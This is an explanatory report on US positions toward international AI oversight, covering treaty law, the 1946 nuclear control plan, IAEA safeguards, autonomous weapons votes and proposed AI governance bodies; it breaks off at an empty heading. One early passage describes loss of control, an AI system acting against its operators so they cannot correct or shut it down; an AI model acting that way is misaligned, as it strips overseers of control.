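# US opposition to international AI safety oversight and the diplomatic record on global AI governance

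## What international oversight of AI would involve

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several states jointly supervise AI developers, in addition to anything each state does under its own laws. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations (UN), researchers and AI companies have proposed bodies to do this. In the strict sense, an international oversight body is an organisation of several states with power to set standards for AI developers, check compliance or act on breaches. As of December 2026, no such body has worldwide membership. The United States, home to the leading developers, promoted voluntary cooperation in 2023 and 2024. Since 2025 it has openly rejected "global governance" of AI, a term its officials use for rules or institutions that would apply across all or most states, but it has agreed to limited talks with China.

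Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves fast. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but by April 2025 the smallest version of the company's GPT-4.1 scored higher on the capabilities index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The American one has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025. Such an institute answers to its own government, so it is not an international oversight body, even when it shares methods with institutes abroad.

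The case for international oversight of AI rests on dangers that no state can contain alone. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. The risks they cover fall into three groups, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as those on labour markets. Advocates of international bodies mostly cite two of these risks. One is misuse, since a capable model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and both malware and pathogens can spread across borders. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a possibility. Misuse is hardest to prevent and trace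 with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If one country permits the publication of such a model, people in every other country can get it too.

### Five functions and what they cost

International bodies do several kinds of work, which people often conflate when arguing about AI. Each kind limits a member's sovereignty, its right to decide matters within its own territory, but some limit it much more than others.

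Of the forms of international oversight, scientific assessment requires the least of governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has no authority over anyone's emissions. Scientists review published research for it, and member governments approve the summaries line by line. A government that takes part risks little more than having to answer for findings it dislikes. The nations at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a similar series of reports on AI, which Bengio chairs. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser, but the experts writing the reports kept full discretion over the content. The reports make no specific policy recommendations, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted.

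Hosting discussion requires almost as little of member states. The UN General Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the UN Charter and make recommendations on it. Members pay dues and may be outvoted, but the recommendations do not bind them.

International standards can constrain states, though less through legal force than through the risk of losing access abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for matters such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of planes. A state that does not want to follow a standard can notify ICAO that its own practice differs. But other states need not recognise certificates that fall below ICAO's minimum standards, so a government that opts out may leave its own airlines unable to fly abroad.

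Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word, and it usually involves letting outsiders inspect sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and commercial chemical plants, whose owners have trade secrets to protect. The United States accepted these inspections in 1997, but the Senate attached conditions, one of which bars samples taken on American soil from being sent to laboratories abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on a similar principle. For AI, the equivalent might be access to data centres or to records of how a company trained a model.

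States give up the most when they accept enforcement, because they can lose a case and then be penalised. When a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a trade dispute and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. The United States joined in 1995 and later objected to the WTO's rulings. From 2017 it blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal.

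American acceptance does not fall steadily along this scale. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations, listed in *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026). The list includes the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, as well as the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the International Law Commission, which drafts legal texts for states to consider. None of these can inspect or punish anyone. The list does not include the OPCW, the IAEA, ICAO or the WTO, two of which send inspectors into American facilities. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (JURIST, 2026), objected that many of the 66 "promote radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

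On this evidence, a body's subject and perceived politics mattered more than its powers. The list may change, because the memorandum leaves the wider review open, and the US can stay in an organisation without approving of it. Still, the IPCC's case is evidence against assuming that Washington would accept an AI panel because it was purely scientific.

### The legal weight of a text

How far a body can go depends on the instrument behind it. Five kinds recur in AI diplomacy.

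| Instrument | How states adopt it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | Governments at the meeting add their names | None in law; moral and political pressure only |
| General Assembly resolution | By consensus or by vote, with no veto | A recommendation, outside a few internal matters such as the UN budget |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Can bind every UN member |
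| Treaty | Negotiation and signature, then usually ratification by each state | Binds the states that join |
| Agency charter | As a treaty | Binds members, and fixes what the agency may decide later |

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. According to Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), the Assembly's resolutions carry political and moral weight because of its universal membership. Most resolutions need a simple majority. Those on what the Charter considers important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security, need two-thirds of the members present and voting, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

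However, about 80 per cent of the Assembly's resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations. Consensus is looser than unanimity because it requires only that no state asks for a vote. A government can let a text through while disliking parts of it, and then explain its reservations aloud. A single government can also end consensus by asking for a recorded vote, which puts its dissent on file, but it cannot stop the resolution alone. Its opposition can still weaken the result in practice, because states that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out. An AI resolution that passes over American objections therefore has the least influence in the country where companies build most of the leading models.

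The UN Security Council can make decisions that legally bind all UN members. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council cannot impose an AI rule on either of the two leading AI powers against its will.

Once states have ratified an agency's founding treaty, the agency may make further decisions without going back to every parliament. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, adopts new standards by a two-thirds vote. A government wary of oversight therefore has reason to study a charter's voting rule as closely as the duties it initially imposes.

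### How the United States binds itself

In international law, a treaty is any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect. As the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains, the term in American constitutional law covers only agreements that the president has ratified after Senate approval.

The US executive branch negotiates and signs treaties, but signing alone does not make most modern treaties binding. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds must consent, and then ratifies it, normally by exchanging or depositing a formal instrument. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop a treaty. A signed treaty can go unratified for decades. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the main rules on how treaties work, in 1970 and has never ratified it.

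The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, describes how the Senate attaches reservations, which limit the obligations the United States accepts, and understandings, which specify how the country interprets a clause. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. The chemical-sample condition arose this way, and an AI treaty with inspections would likely prompt similar ones.

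By the estimates Mulligan cites, more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The president's authority to make them can come from ordinary legislation, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement and membership of the WTO, or from an earlier treaty. The president can also rely on constitutional powers alone, as Richard Nixon did for the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Non-binding instruments, which include summit declarations, rank below all of these.

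It is unsettled which legal route a serious AI agreement would need. No court has defined which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. The legal scholar John Yoo has argued that arms control agreements must, but commercial agreements need not. An agreement to limit or inspect the training of frontier models could plausibly count as either. Congress could also authorise a class of agreements in advance, as it did in the 2018 CLOUD Act, which allowed data-sharing deals with certain foreign governments. Whatever form an agreement takes, many provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. This would very likely apply to a provision giving foreign inspectors the right to enter a private company's data centre.

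A president can enter an executive agreement quickly, and a successor can leave it just as quickly. Barack Obama's administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement, Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on returning to office in January 2025. A treaty is harder to enter but perhaps not much harder to leave. The Senate consented to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and Trump directed withdrawal from it in the January 2026 memorandum on his authority alone. The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 1979. Other governments weighing an American promise on AI therefore have to consider that the next president may abandon it, whether it is a treaty or an executive agreement.

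### The American share of models and computing power

They might still badly want the promise, because so much of what they would oversee is American. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at the top of its index (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI found, in data running to December 2025, that developers in the United States had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

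Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates updated through the autumn of 2026, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ownership is also concentrated in American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent by Epoch AI's count, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

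Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it marks this figure as speculative. That is more than a hundred times its estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November. Outsiders have to estimate these figures because companies have stopped disclosing the details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. An international body would need either the companies' consent or American legal backing to get this information.

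American membership would not be enough. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and China is a strong second in AI models. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, though its list is hand-picked and not meant to be complete. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones, which would give inspectors many more companies to check. If the lag of four to 14 months holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model will appear in a Chinese one within that time, quite possibly with weights that anyone can download.

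## American choices before 2023: nuclear control and the first AI principles

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a stronger lead than American companies now have in AI. That year it proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, including American plants. The plan failed, and in 1957 the United States helped found a weaker agency that inspects nuclear material without owning it. The US diplomatic record on AI began in 2019 with a set of voluntary principles.

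### The offer of 1946

In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. To prepare an American answer, a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, turned to a group of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape the group's ideas.

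Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed that an international authority own the dangerous nuclear plants and control the uranium that supplied them, leaving only harmless work to individual nations. They rejected the simplest scheme, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, because the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. If governments ran such plants, inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions, and a government could switch to weapons at short notice.

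*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, acknowledged that the plan, once in full operation, would eliminate nearly everything that gave the United States its preferred position. The consultants thought this acceptable because the American monopoly would end anyway, and the plan would only make it end sooner.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, because its inspectors would need to understand bombs to recognise illicit work on them. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world.

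Ownership was also meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, then any such plant in national hands was a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that Baruch went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal on automatic punishment. He listed offences that ranged from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the penalties. The UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council such a veto. Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate.

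The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch also made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes", which gave the Senate a say. Meanwhile, the US Navy and Army tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

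### Why the plan failed

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that it would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require states to destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's draft allowed three months for this. Arrangements for checking compliance would come later.

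The two governments therefore disagreed about whether international controls or American disarmament should come first. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had a nuclear arsenal. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether other countries were building bombs. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first, and neither had much reason to trust the other.

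The proposal to abolish the veto made matters worse. Time's *international faces to the sun*, a report from that month, describes warm applause for Baruch's speech but private complaints from delegates that the veto clause was "unrealistic". The commission nevertheless adopted the plan's main principles on 30 December 1946. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the proposal to end its veto.

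By 1948 Soviet delegates had softened their position on timing and would accept a ban and a control system that took effect simultaneously, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. They still rejected the majority's plan. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later.

Historians and AI researchers explain the failure differently. A review of the literature, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux argues that rivals will likewise not think an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This interpretation fits the sequence Baruch proposed, though the consultants had expected the lead to disappear once the plan was complete.

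A fairer offer might also have failed. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. If he wanted the bomb regardless of what he was offered, dropping the veto clause would have removed an objection but would not have produced a deal.

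### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953 in a much reduced form. The IAEA, which began work in 1957 with the United States as a member, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Governments and companies still own and run their nuclear plants. The 1946 consultants had warned against a similar arrangement, and most of the IAEA's methods are ways of managing the risk of diversion it creates.

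Most countries accept inspection through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each such state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the design of the plants that hold it. Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does, of what enters and leaves each area of a plant. At intervals they take stock, and inspectors compare the books with what they count, weigh and sample for themselves. The central sum is:

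material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

In a perfect system the answer would be zero, but measurements are never exact, and small errors matter at a large plant. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is eight kilograms. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

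If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the IAEA's 35-member board. The board can find a state in non-compliance by a vote that no country can veto. For binding penalties, however, it must refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after a referral in 2006, but did nothing after the board referred Syria in 2011, because Russia and China were opposed. Penalties are therefore still subject to the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

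Accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly checked declared fuel but had no practical way to look into the neighbouring buildings. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. It binds only the states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A state can also leave the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

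The United States is one of five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which does not require them to accept inspections. It nevertheless offered its civilian plants for inspection under an agreement in force since 1980, partly to answer complaints from Germany and Japan that inspections would burden only their industries. The agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA chooses which eligible plants to inspect, and inspects few.

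Nuclear technology is also unusually well suited to this kind of control. As *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out, it depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model's parameters can copy them. This is a difficulty for all proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

### Voluntary principles, 2019 and 2020

The first intergovernmental AI principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Its 36 members and six other countries endorsed them on 22 May 2019, with the support of Donald Trump's first administration. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, and be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results. Systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives, and those who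 build or run them should be accountable. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, including on research funding and worker training.

An OECD recommendation has no legal force. Members are expected to follow it, and the OECD reports on what they do, but nobody inspects companies or judges whether a system is safe. The text lets each government decide how much safety is enough. An American official could sign it without committing Congress or any developer to anything specific.

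A month later, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought in China and Russia, which are not OECD members. The leaders' declaration called the principles "non-binding". So as early as 2019 the United States had agreed with China on general statements about safe AI, so long as neither had to prove it was following them.

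The United States was more hesitant about a new institution, even a modest one among allies. In December 2018, Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. By the 2019 G7 summit, the United States was the only member that had not backed it. American officials said the panel might duplicate the OECD's work and lead to heavy-handed rules that slowed innovation.

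American officials changed their minds about joining the body, by then called the Global Partnership on AI, in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, explained the change to the Associated Press by saying that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. The partnership started work that June with 15 founding members, including India and the European Union but not China. Its experts studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but they could not require anyone to act. These limited powers had not been enough to persuade the United States to join in 2019. The partnership merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

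### Autonomous weapons

The United States has consistently refused other governments' requests for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

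The United States has accepted nonbinding texts there. In 2019 it and the other parties approved 11 guiding principles, one of which holds that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive had already required that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not ban such weapons, and a later administration could rewrite it.

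The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up the subject in 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution that year by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* does not list the United States among the states that voted against or abstained. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that in December 2024 the full Assembly called for informal talks in New York by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

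On 1 December 2025 the United States joined them in voting against that year's resolution, as did Burundi and Israel. The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with China among the 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), encourages further exchanges and urges the parties to the weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations", but it does not limit any weapon. It also affirms, as the United States does, that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons.

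The United States opposed two related resolutions that day. One, which passed by 167 votes to 5, arranged informal discussions in Geneva on military AI. The other, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Russia also voted against it. But the American, British and French governments had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes are poor evidence that they want to automate those decisions. They may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. Support for action on autonomous weapons has since held steady. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a count, apparently from autumn 2026, that is almost the same as the previous year's.

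The convention's parties came to a decision of their own in November 2026. A group of experts had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. By September more than 70 states considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month all 128 parties agreed on a text, although campaigners quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

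In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments could adopt and revise non-binding rules faster than a treaty, without creating one set of obligations for states that ratify and another for those that do not.

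A precise weapon may well kill fewer bystanders than a crude one, and humanitarian law does apply to any weapon. But that law does not settle how much human control it requires, which is what the negotiations would be about. Human Rights Watch, which Edwards also cites, warns that it may be unclear who is accountable when an autonomous attack goes wrong. The claim about speed is hard to reconcile with a request for five more years, after talks that began in 2014. The objection to separate legal regimes applies to every treaty that some states decline to join, including several that the United States has ratified.

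The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. American opposition alone would have been enough to block a treaty, but so would Russia's, so it is hard to say how much difference the American position made. Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia.

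### Which agreements Washington accepts

The AI cases only partly support the conclusion that the United States accepts voluntary principles among allies and refuses binding limits. The OECD principles and the long US resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons fit that pattern. The G20 principles fit only in part, because they were voluntary but included China and Russia. The Global Partnership on AI also fits poorly, since the United States stayed out for a year even though it was a voluntary body of friendly states.

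The nuclear record is less consistent with US opposition to international oversight. In 1946 the United States proposed binding nuclear limits far stricter than anything now proposed for AI, although it would have been the last to disarm. It later accepted limits that took effect on both sides. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 1997 the United States also agreed to let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

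In those cases a rival gave up something comparable, and inspectors could check that it had. The IAEA asks even more of most other countries than of the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons would offer Washington less. Russia opposes one, and an inspector who examines a drone may not be able to tell whether its software can attack without human approval, or whether an update will soon let it do so. One plausible explanation, though it rests on few cases, is that American governments object less to binding rules as such than to rules that a rival might ignore undetected.

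It does not explain the votes of December 2025, because the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI mainly asked states to keep talking, which left nothing to verify. The United States had not opposed such talks on autonomous weapons in 2023 or 2024. The change came with Trump's second administration, but his first had endorsed the OECD and G20 principles. Some officials also served in both administrations. Kratsios, who took the United States into the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025.

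## Designs for an international AI authority

If American governments mainly object to rules that a rival could break undetected, an AI authority with binding powers would have to be good at detecting violations before the United States would consider joining. The designs published since 2023 differ in how much verification they need. A ban on large training runs would be nearly worthless without inspectors, whereas a panel that reviews research needs none.

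*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the early ideas by function into four models, after considering which tasks need international action and which existing bodies do similar work. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about risks and benefits, much as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would buy or develop AI systems for countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers the computing power and model access they need.

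One body could take on several of these jobs, but some conflict. An organisation that spreads capable AI to poorer countries and also restrains dangerous AI would have a double mandate like the IAEA's. Other authors have proposed stricter institutions than any of Ho and colleagues' four models.

| Design | Main job | What a member state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Review the evidence | Very little |
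| Joint laboratory | Study or build advanced AI for all members | Money and talent; in the strictest version, its own frontier companies |
| Certification of states | Audit national regulators | Some control over its AI law, and trade with states that fail |
| Inspecting agency | Set standards, inspect developers, restrict them | Secrecy, and the final word on some models |
| Compute treaty | Ban training above a set size | The right to build larger models |
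| Body with a brake on releases | Set standards, delay new models | Control over when its companies release |

### An inspecting agency

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they deployed a model and set security requirements for it. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies would first follow some of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then make them law.

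The founders wanted the agency to have a narrow remit. Smaller models would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say. They also suggested two stronger measures, a joint project run by major governments and an agreed annual limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. They rejected an outright halt, partly because it would require something like a global surveillance regime. But an agency with a threshold must also find every project above it, including hidden ones, which would require much the same kind of surveillance on a narrower scale.

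António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. A month later, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he also named ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. The IPCC does not carry out inspections, so he supported a new UN body of some kind more than inspections in particular.

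### A scientific panel or a joint laboratory

In October 2023, a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed one of the more modest designs, an International Panel on AI Safety. It would regularly assess the state of AI and its risks, and leave policy to governments.

Ho and colleagues expected such a panel to have trouble assessing frontier AI. The science is young and the most worrying risks concern models that nobody has built yet, whereas climate scientists had decades of measurements to summarise by 1988. Speed is also a problem, because the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, while a much smaller model overtook GPT-4 in about two. The UN has since created a scientific panel that reports every year.

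Proposals for a joint laboratory usually cite CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of equipment. Ho and colleagues described a modest version, the AI Safety Project. They worried that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, and that those companies might refuse it access for fear of leaks.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would forbid such work everywhere else. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan applied the same logic to dangerous nuclear plants. MAGIC differs from CERN, which never required members to close their own accelerators. The United States would have to shut down the frontier work of several of its most valuable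 companies or hand it over to the consortium. Whoever ran the consortium would also hold a monopoly on a very powerful technology.

### Certifying regulators, with trade as the penalty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how a state oversees its AI developers, then audit the state. National regulators would license and inspect the companies, an arrangement meant to avoid sending in foreign inspectors.

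Countries that failed an audit would face trade restrictions. Member states would pass laws banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those countries. ICAO already audits national aviation authorities, and individual governments can ban airlines from countries with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks then treat business with those countries more warily.

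This design would impose less on American companies than an inspecting agency would, because an American regulator would examine them under American law and foreign auditors would examine only the regulator. Small states would also have a strong reason to join, since they depend on access to chips and large markets and could lose it by staying out.

The same mechanism works poorly against the United States. If Washington stayed out, members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, which by 2026 would include much of the world's software. This would also cut them off from the leading models. Customs officers would struggle to tell which AI had helped to design a machine part or write a program. And because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could move a suspect project into its defence ministry.

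### A treaty on training compute

The most fully drafted treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the treaty's articles. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. People could keep using current, safe applications.

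The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, in which developers refine an existing model. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, would have to move them to monitored sites.

These limits are far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from 2025, at about four times the cap and, more roughly, Grok 4 at 500 times. The treaty would therefore stop Chinese developers of open-weight models as well as the American leaders. This partly answers the complaint that such agreements freeze one country's advantage, though the United States would still own most of the world's chips.

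The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban, developers could use better methods to keep making progress under a fixed cap. The ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a small computer and a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but conceded that new methods could weaken it and that the political will did not exist.

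### The UN advisers' answer in 2024

Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and an exchange for technical standards. It also proposed a training network, a global fund and a framework for sharing data to help poorer countries. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate these efforts.

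The advisers considered an agency but decided against recommending one at that stage. They wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. They gave more attention to unequal participation, finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of the seven international AI initiatives, including the OECD principles, that they examined outside the UN. A light structure that all 193 UN members could join was a reasonable response to this. Governments took up the panel and the dialogue, which the UN established in 2025.

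Waiting for clearer danger is risky if institutions take a long time to build. The IAEA took more than three years to set up, and its inspectors needed decades more to develop methods for finding secret nuclear plants. The advisers also did not define when the risks would be serious enough to justify an agency, so a government opposed to one can always say it is too early.

### Anthropic's proposal

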